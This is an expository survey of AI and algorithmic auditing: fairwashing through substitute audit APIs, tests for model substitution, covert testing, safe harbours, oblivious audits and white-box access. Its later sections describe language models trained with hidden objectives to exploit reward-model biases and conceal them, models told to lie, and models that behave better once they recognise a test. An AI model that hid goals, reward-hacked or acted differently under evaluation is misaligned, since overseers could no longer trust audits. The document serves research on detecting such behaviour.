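*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, substantially revised in 2026) proves a general version of the problem. The proof assumes that the company knows the auditor's questions and fairness measure. If the company's real system passes, the company has no reason to cheat. If the system fails, the company can connect the API to a substitute that passes. If the substitute answers consistently, its answers could have come from an honest company with a fair system. Extra queries do not help, because they only tell the auditor more about the substitute.

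A company that narrowly fails a test needs to alter very few answers. Let μ be the true ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates, τ the legal threshold and Y the acceptance rate of the better-treated group. Let γ be the share of the other group's rejections that the API reports as acceptances. The ratio the auditor sees is then

reported ratio = μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y,

and it reaches the threshold when

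γ ≥ (τ − μ) / (1/Y − μ).

In the hiring example, μ is 0.70, Y is 0.30 and τ is 0.80, so γ must be at least 3.8%. The real tool rejects 79 of every 100 women, and the vendor would need to report three of those 79 as accepted. That would raise the women's reported acceptance rate from 21% to 24%, which is four-fifths of the men's 30%.

This inequality follows from the derivation in the paper's appendix if one ignores sampling error. The paper's Theorem 1 gives a different formula, which has the wrong sign. Its denominator, τ − 1/Y, is always negative for a threshold of 0.80 because an acceptance rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives a negative share of altered answers. The mistake also affects the paper's formula for an audit budget, but not its argument that the auditor needs a second source.

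### Checking the API against a second source

A second source is evidence of the system's behaviour that the company does not control. In the hiring example it could be employers' shortlisting records, and for a social network it could be what users see in the app. The protocol that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose has six steps:

1. The company builds an audit API at the regulator's request.
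2. The auditor submits its queries.
3. The company answers them with its real system or with a substitute.
4. The auditor records the answers.
5. The auditor collects observations from the second source, matches them to API answers and counts the mismatches.
6. The auditor gives two separate verdicts. It finds the system unfair if the API's answers fail the fairness test, and the company manipulative if there are more mismatches than matching errors can explain.

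Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give separate verdicts on discrimination and concealment because the two call for different legal responses. A company can fail only the first test by openly presenting a biased system, or only the second by successfully disguising the bias.

But their word "manipulative" is stronger than the evidence supports. They argue that where an API and a public website should match exactly, any discrepancy would immediately signal intentional manipulation, and they give TikTok's API as an example. Yet Entrena-Serrano and colleagues traced some of TikTok's gaps to a batch fault and a published exclusion. In the hiring example, the vendor's API could reproduce the scores accurately and still not match the shortlists, because recruiters applied a filter after scoring. "Inconsistent" would be fairer, and the regulator could then investigate why.

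### How many mismatches are too many

The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. A hiring API might take an applicant's gender as input, while the CVs in the second source give only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guess gender from the last letter of the first name and treat each wrong guess as a mismatch. The ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate for measuring bias, but an auditor who knows how often they are wrong can still use them to match records.

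The guesses in their main experiment were 94.2% accurate, so an honest company would produce a mismatch in 5.8% of checks, or about 7 in 127. If a company alters a share γ of its answers, the mismatch rate becomes

γ × 0.942 + (1 − γ) × 0.058.

The first term covers altered answers that a correct match exposes, and the second covers honest answers that a bad match makes look wrong. With 10% of answers altered, the rate is 14.6%, or about 19 mismatches in 127 checks. The number varies by chance, so the auditor needs a cut-off. If it flags a company at 13 or more mismatches, the binomial distribution gives these results:

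| Share of answers altered | Average mismatches in 127 checks | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.3% |
| 3% | 10.7 | 28% |
| 5% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |
| 20% | 29.8 | Over 99% |

The hiring vendor would need to alter only about 3% of the answers about women to hide discrimination. Even an auditor who used all 127 checks on answers about women would probably miss this, and would need roughly 800 checks to have a 90% chance of catching it. Severe discrimination is easier to catch, because the company has to alter more answers to hide it.

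The calculation also depends heavily on the 94.2% figure. A company that supplied this figure could claim that the matching method was only 85.4% accurate. The auditor would then expect about 19 mismatches from an honest company, as many as a company altering 10% of its answers would produce. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that the auditor must calibrate the method with outside data, such as a census, and never with information from the company.

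Independent calibration can go wrong too. The method's 94.2% accuracy was measured on a dataset with names added from a list of 20 that are popular in France, and real applicants' names vary far more. If the method were only 90% accurate in practice and the auditor did not know it, an honest company would have about an even chance of being flagged.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations with US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women received a positive prediction at 24% of the men's rate, so the simulated company had to alter 32% of women's negative results to appear fair. With 127 cross-checks in a total budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the alterations 70% of the time. The paper's formula gives a detection rate close to 100%, perhaps because it assumes that every check is equally likely to hit an altered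 answer, while the company altered only answers about women. When the company chose more selectively which answers to alter, detection fell to 37%.

A 37% chance of detection is poor for certifying that a company is honest, but it may be enough to deter cheating. The company in the earlier incentive table saves 5 million by not complying, but a 37% chance of a 100 million penalty gives it an expected loss of 37 million. The regulator would still need to prove intent to impose a penalty for deception, and mismatches alone would not prove it.

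### Testing which language model an API serves

Auditors of language models also have to check that an API serves the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model but, intentionally or not, serves another, such as a smaller model from the same family. A safety test of the advertised model would then be weak evidence about the one people use. Auditors compare sets of answers to detect a substitution, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and a single answer is rarely enough.

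Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from commercial APIs with answers from the original weights of Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download. Their test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word. It then calculates

distance = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

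If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and see how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 Llama services in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark to its text or set it up incorrectly, so the differences do not prove that providers had swapped models. Some services, however, differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have.

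The evidence of false claims is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", which offer access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is unavailable or hard to pay for. Answers from some of their endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests) were consistent with the resellers making deceptive claims about the model.

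*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual prompts and send only those to the real model, so an auditor's prompts should look like ordinary use. A provider could also swap models for only some requests, which changes the overall pattern of answers much less. Honest providers also complicate the comparison because they choose different settings for the same model, including temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

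*API-TAIL* (October 2026) tries to separate these harmless differences from partial substitution. It first calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for a single temperature across the batch, because a provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares that count with the number the real model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

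Using 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a simulated provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it. *API-TAIL* also reports that adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests, when they had to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions in its short-answer trials.

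These tolerances suit a customer who wants the right model, but they can be too loose for an auditor of a deployed system. *API-TAIL* counts a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate setting, even though the prompt can greatly change how a model treats its users. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that after routine changes by an honest provider, a model's name may no longer refer to the system an evaluator tested. An audit report should therefore record the date and configuration of each test, and the auditor should repeat the tests after updates.

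*API-TAIL* also needs the advertised model's weights, which the developers of most leading models do not release. *KBF* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) avoid this requirement by comparing a reseller's answers with those from a trusted reference, such as the developer's official API. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but an auditor of the developer itself has no independent reference. The auditor can still compare the audit API with the service ordinary customers use, as long as the developer cannot tell which customer is the auditor.

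## Testing that the company cannot recognise or does not arrange

When an auditor uses an audit API, the company knows who is asking and can read every question. Even when a regulator tests the product through tools that are open to everyone, the company can often work out what the regulator is looking for.

### The Meta Ad Library

Meta launched its Ad Library in 2018 so that anyone could search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as investment schemes with fake celebrity endorsements. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (December 2025) draws on internal company documents to describe how Meta's staff responded. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted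 the ads that looked like scams, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually, their searches found no scam ads for four days in a row.

Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Japan did not impose the requirement. A prominent legislator had praised the fall in fraudulent ads, but that does not prove that the clean-up changed the government's mind, and the responsible ministry declined to comment. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

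Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads, because they disappear from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions presumably protected some users. But the number of scam ads in the library is a good guide to the number on the platform only if the searches that Meta cleaned up are typical of the rest. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual keywords find 1,000 of them. If the company deletes those 1,000, the regulators see a 100% fall, but the true fall is 10%. Stone also cited a 50% drop in users' reports of scams over the past year. That is better evidence because users do not search from a list of keywords, although the figure comes from Meta itself.

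A test therefore loses value when the company can see or predict its questions, even if every answer is true. The regulators could have made their searches harder to predict by drawing keywords at random from a long list and changing them each time. They could also have checked what users were seeing.

### Four ways to test without the company's help

An auditor can create test accounts, scrape public pages, collect data from users or pay for the product like any other customer. The auditor can also use data from any of these methods to check what an audit API returns.

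An auditor can use a test account to pose as a user and record what the system does, as Bekavac and Mayer did on TikTok and Instagram. The auditor can also run experiments, for instance by creating two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age. Even identical accounts rarely receive exactly the same feed, so the auditor also needs some identical pairs to measure the ordinary variation. A few dozen scripted accounts cannot represent millions of people or show how many real users saw the same content, and the company may recognise the script and treat the accounts as bots.

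An auditor can test the hiring tool with fictitious job applications, which are the equivalent of test accounts. The auditor sends matched CVs to real employers and counts how many make the shortlist. This covers the whole process, including the recruiters' gender filter, which the test of the scoring model missed. If the tool and its users shortlist 30% of the men and 21% of the women, about 370 applications from each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the result would not show whether the software or the recruiters caused it, and each fake application wastes an employer's time.

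Scraping means using a program to copy public web pages. It can collect far more material than test accounts, and an auditor who repeats it can see what has disappeared since the last visit. The sample depends on where the program starts. A search for slurs will find hateful posts, but the auditor would also need to sample other posts to estimate what share of all posts are hateful. Scraping does not capture private messages or personalised feeds. It is of little use for auditing a hiring tool or a chatbot, because most of what these systems produce is never public.

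In a data donation, users give the auditor a copy of their own records, as TikTok users did for Entrena-Serrano and colleagues. This shows what real people saw. But volunteers may differ from other users, and a small group will probably miss rare harms. If a harmful ad reaches one user in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 donors saw it. Donors often download their records from the company, and the company could leave something out. A browser extension that records what appears on screen avoids that problem but usually misses what people see in phone apps. Donated records can also contain information about friends who never agreed to take part.

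An auditor can test a chatbot by buying an ordinary subscription and asking it questions. The answers come from the deployed system, including its system prompt and filters, which a developer's API may not reproduce. The main sampling problem with this method is that the auditor writes the questions. A chatbot that fails on 2% of them might fail far more or less often in real use, and only the provider has records of what users ask. The provider may also change the system during the test or give different customers different versions. An ordinary subscription gives no access to versions reserved for businesses or governments.

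An auditor who buys access as an ordinary customer can still stand out by how they use it. If one account asks hundreds of questions about weapons in an afternoon, the provider's misuse filters may flag the account, and the provider may suspend it. The auditor can spread the questions over several accounts and mix in everyday requests, but this takes longer and may break the provider's rules.

### The legal risks of testing without permission

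A company's terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up, may forbid scraping, false accounts or attempts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Companies have some good reasons for these rules. Scrapers can harvest personal data and overload servers, and someone who wants dangerous instructions can easily claim to be a researcher. But companies can also use the rules against their critics.

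In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that had published studies finding more antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech on the platform after Elon Musk took it over. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, explains in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* that X accused CCDH of breaking X's terms by scraping and argued that the research had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. The institute filed briefs urging the courts to dismiss X's contract claim.

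A district court dismissed the case in March 2024. The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reported that Judge Charles Breyer considered it a case about speech, although X had presented it as one about contract and scraping. X appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on September 30, 2026, but has not ruled. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Even if CCDH wins, a company may still be free to close a researcher's account without going to court.

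Lawsuits are expensive for researchers even when they win. X has also sued Media Matters for America, a liberal media watchdog, in several countries. In December 2025 a US appeals court overturned an order that had stopped X from pursuing its cases in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

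Some researchers in the United States have also faced government action. In 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considers complicit in censoring Americans. The plaintiff in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), a coalition of technology researchers, said the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation. The Knight Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment because it targets people for their views.

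### A safe harbour for AI research

Researchers who test AI models have asked companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A group of 23 researchers, academics and artists published a proposal for one in 2024. Goldman reports in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that they said the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. Over 350 people signed an open letter in support. In 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists judged in 2024 that few had kept that promise.

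*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would agree not to sue researchers who follow their rules for reporting flaws. It would not cover research that is already illegal or that ignores responsible disclosure. Under the technical safe harbour, companies would also agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts or limit their queries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, its lead author said that researchers without connections to the leading labs fear losing access, and that several companies had closed researchers' accounts. Some also worry about their chances of being hired by those companies later.

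Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. HackerOne would benefit if more companies joined its schemes, but the gap it has identified is real. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research.

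Copyright law leaves a similar gap. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, with exemptions that the government reviews every three years. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for AI research, but it indicated that some common testing techniques do not break this law by themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still be illegal. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the head of the Copyright Office as saying that the harms arose from "third-party control of online platforms", not the law itself. This is fair, since an exemption would not stop a company from closing an account, and researchers would need the technical safe harbour as well. The Copyright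 Office is now collecting evidence in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* on proposed exemptions for the three-year period that starts in October 2027.

A safe harbour could make covert testing harder if it protects only researchers who register with the company first, because the company could then recognise their accounts and treat them differently. OpenAI, for example, knows who belongs to its network of outside testers because it selects them through an application process. A company could instead promise protection that researchers can claim after the test, though they would have to trust it to keep the promise. An independent body could also hold the register and reveal a name only when a dispute arises.

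### Hiding the auditor's questions

A regulator that can compel a company to cooperate can also let it know that an audit is under way but hide which of its answers the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a protocol for such an "oblivious" audit. The paper first shows how easily a company can cheat in an ordinary audit. It measures fairness by the difference between two groups' selection rates, whereas New York's rule uses the ratio.

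Suppose an auditor sends the hiring tool 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 60 men (30%) and 42 women (21%), a difference of 0.09. If the regulator tolerates a difference of 0.08, the vendor has to hide a disparity of 0.01. Each rejected woman the vendor reports as shortlisted raises the women's reported rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the vendor needs to change only two answers. In general, the number of changes needed is at least the disparity to be hidden multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

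To catch such changes, the auditor includes some check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public product as an ordinary customer. The chance that at least one of them exposes an altered answer is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Here n is the number of answers in the audit, m is the number the company alters, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that the company does not recognise a given check question as one. If q is 0, the company recognises every check question and can answer them all honestly. Each check question therefore catches the company with probability qm/n, and the formula gives the probability that at least one of the k does. If the company recognises none of the check questions (q = 1) and there are 50 of them among 400 answers, the auditor catches it about 22% of the time when it alters two answers and over 99% of the time when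 it alters 40.

The oblivious audit is meant to force a cheating company to alter a larger share of its answers. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000 applications. The company runs its system on all of them. It then commits to the answers by sending the auditor a short code calculated from them, which lets the auditor detect any later change. The auditor secretly draws 400 of the 2,000 and fetches those answers using a technique called private information retrieval.

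For each answer it wants, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 in the position of that answer and a 0 everywhere else. The company combines the encrypted list with its table of answers and returns an encrypted result. Only the auditor can decrypt it, so the company never learns which answer the auditor fetched. According to Godinot and colleagues, the auditor learns no more about the company's system than it would in an ordinary audit of the same size. The cryptography takes about 0.12 seconds per query for a one-gigabyte database.

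Suppose the 2,000 applications in the hiring example come from equal numbers of men and women, with the same shortlisting rates as before. The vendor can bring the overall difference down to 0.08 by altering 10 answers, or 0.5%, the same share as in the ordinary audit. But it does not know which 200 men and 200 women the auditor will draw, and the difference in such a sample typically varies by about 0.04, so the vendor would still fail about half the time. It would need to alter about 60 answers, or 3%, to have a 90% chance of passing. With fifty unrecognised check questions, the auditor would then catch it about 78% of the time, up from 22%. The same variation also weakens the audit, because a vendor that altered nothing would pass about four times in ten. The auditor would need a larger sample to detect such a small disparity.

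The gain thus depends on how sure the company wants to be of passing. Godinot and colleagues describe their theorem as a lower limit on the number of changes, but it proves that a certain number is enough. For the vendor's 90% chance of passing, their formula gives about 200 changes, although 90 would close the gap completely. In their experiments, they calculated detection rates for three datasets, assuming that a company wants to hide half of its disparity and recognises a fifth of the check questions. With 50 check questions, detection of racial disparity in the COMPAS reoffending data rose from 68% under the ordinary audit to 90% under the oblivious one. In every case they report, the company removes the whole disparity under the oblivious audit but needs to remove only half under the ordinary one. Detection improves because the company therefore alters about twice the share of answers.

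Detection remained poor when one group was small. In a dataset of social media posts, where the smallest group made up about 8% of the candidates, 50 check questions caught the company only 2.8% of the time. Drawing equal numbers from each group would help, as would a larger set of candidates.

The protocol also has limits that more data would not remove. The company has to cooperate by answering the whole candidate set and running the cryptography, so the protocol suits a regulator with legal powers better than an outside researcher. The proofs cover only one measure of fairness, and only for systems that give yes-or-no answers. Godinot and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to other measures, but a chatbot's free-text answers would be much harder to handle.

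A more serious problem is that the company knows the whole candidate set and could use a fairer model to answer all of it, just as it could with an audit API. Only the check questions could then reveal the switch, so an oblivious audit still needs some covert testing of the real product. In a stronger version, the auditor would encrypt the questions and the company's system would process them without decrypting them. This would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but it takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

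### When the model recognises the test

An advanced language model may detect a test even if the company does not know about it. Evaluators reported in 2026 that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Hiding the auditor's identity does not help if the questions look artificial. Auditors can make their tests more realistic by using conversations donated by real users. Realistic testing is harder for AI agents that act on other computer systems, because the auditor must also build a convincing copy of those systems or risk letting the agent act on real ones.

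## How much deeper access improves an audit

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Companies that have to open a system to auditors tend to prefer giving them query access. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

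An auditor who can only send queries can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones will cause problems. If someone secretly trained the hiring tool to give top marks to any CV containing a particular eight-letter code, an auditor trying codes at random would almost certainly miss it, because there are about 209 billion possibilities. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would change the output, and use them to guide the search. They can also alter the activations directly and see whether harmful behaviour appears, without first finding the input that triggers it.

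Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a small set of examples, can reveal abilities that queries miss. A developer may have trained a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons without removing the underlying knowledge, and an auditor limited to queries would see only the refusals. If a little more training brings the answers back, anyone who obtains the weights could get them too.

Documents and code also let an auditor tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked the answer, which a black-box tester cannot do. The difference matters if some customers get the model without the filter. With the training data, an auditor can trace a fault to its origin and check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

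Casper and colleagues showed which techniques each level of access makes possible. They had less evidence of how much deeper access would improve real audits, because by early 2024 outside auditors had rarely had more than black-box access to the leading proprietary models. Newer experiments have measured the improvement, which varies greatly with the question the auditor is asking.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

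*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) simulated auditors with different resources. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it received and how many parameters it had. They ran every combination 64 times, then looked for combinations that performed equally well to see how far one resource could replace another.

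The fairness task used 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers, trained with different gaps between their average predictions for two groups. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses and estimated the gap. Its score was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true gap. If the true gaps in two classifiers are 0.09 and 0.20, and the probe estimates 0.14 and 0.17, its errors are 0.05 and 0.03 and the mean is 0.04.

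Access to more of the classifier's internals cut this error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the classifier. Extra queries make the averages more precise, as in the API audit of the hiring tool. In practice, access to the weights also brings extra queries, because the auditor can then run as many as its computers allow.

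The manipulation task tested whether a probe could detect a falsified answer. When the auditor asked about one input, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar input that led to the opposite decision. With the hiring tool, the auditor would submit a rejected CV and receive the result for a similar CV that made the shortlist. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

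Probes given only the yes-or-no predictions had an average AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the average by 0.08. Adding the internal layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

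This is the study's best result for advocates of deeper access, but it applies to an auditor with nothing to compare the answers with. The cross-checks that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed can expose false answers without any internals. The result also depends on the simulated developer cheating by supplying genuine internals for the wrong input. If a company instead ran a fairer substitute model on the right input, this kind of probe would detect no mismatch between the input and the internals. An auditor with white-box access to a system the company supplies therefore still needs a second source.

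### Detecting lies in language models

The lie-detection task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive when classifying a statement as true or false. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

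The table shows the average scores Goyal and colleagues report. The last column converts them into the share of lies an auditor would catch while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. The conversion assumes the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the auditor has | AUROC | Lies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 57% |
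| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 90% |
| Maximum data and access, familiar kind of lie | 0.99 | 95% |
| Maximum data and access, unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 | 15% |

An auditor with access to one internal layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no access to internals. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

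These averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for the lack of access to internals. A regulator that set an access rule after testing only Gemma would underestimate how much access auditors of other models need.

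The fall to 0.67 is more worrying. The unfamiliar lies included claiming not to know something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. On the second kind, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, and adding layers did the same for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

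### Is more access always better?

In principle, extra access cannot hurt an auditor who uses it perfectly, because such an auditor can ignore it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this and put an upper limit on the gain. Suppose the auditor wants to predict a model's answer to a new question and already has some past answers and perhaps the model's own explanation. Then

0 ≤ best accuracy with internals − best accuracy without ≤ √(I/2).

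Here I is the information about the new answer that the internal evidence adds to what the auditor already has. It is measured in nats, a unit like the bit but based on natural logarithms. White-box access does not help with that question if I is zero, and can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points if I is 0.005.

The probes did worse with more access because they used it imperfectly. A human auditor can make the same mistake by trusting a detector that worked well in the laboratory. More access always lets an auditor find out more in principle, but the auditor won't reliably do so, and providing the access has costs for the company.

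There are good reasons not to turn these numbers into rules. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters each. The largest fairness probe was over 200 times the size of the model it audited, a ratio that no auditor of a leading language model will match. The simulated auditors could not choose their next query based on the last answer, read documents or interview engineers. They also trained on examples whose true answers the researchers knew, and real auditors often lack such examples. Some of the published charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the auditor performed. On the other hand, a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

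Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together, and that a company unwilling to reveal internals might offer more data instead. That exchange looks reasonable for a discrimination audit, but their results support it less for lie detection.

### The search for a hidden objective

Simulated probes are useful for answering narrow questions, but auditors often have to work out for themselves what is wrong with a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues studied this task with an "auditing game", in which teams investigated a language model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do.

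*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its hidden objective, which was to get high scores from a reward model, at the user's expense if necessary. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers, and developers often use one in training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

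*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only API access, while the successful teams had the weights and the training data. This game is weak evidence that white-box access matters, though people often cite it as proof, because it involved one model and only one team without deeper access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API-only team. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data.

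Later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that researchers repeated the investigation with AI agents as auditors, giving them a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features. The agents could succeed if the researchers had trained the tool on the target's own training data, but failed when the documents about the invented study were left out. The tool may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the data.

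Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a different tool they call a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the audited model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool found the root of the hidden objective without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. They typically provoked an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an unlikely recipe, and found that the descriptions linked it to known biases of reward models.

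More data did not always help these agents. Those that could search only the early training documents, which included the invented study, did better than those that could search the whole training set. Agents with the whole set tended to search the records of later training, where they expected misbehaviour to start.

The tool has serious weaknesses. It often invents details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading its descriptions for recurring themes. When they applied it to a later layer, it missed the reward-model connection. An outside auditor would also need the weights and enough computing power to train two large models. Since Anthropic built both the tool and the target, an independent repeat would be valuable.

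Anthropic has also used the tool on models it was about to release, where nobody had planted an answer for it to find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions written in English. The tool's descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Staff confirmed this hypothesis when it led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

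The tool also helps detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its replies. The tool flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, gives a rate below 1% for real conversations with Claude. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly a model's internals represent the idea of a test.

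### When better prompts beat internal access

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

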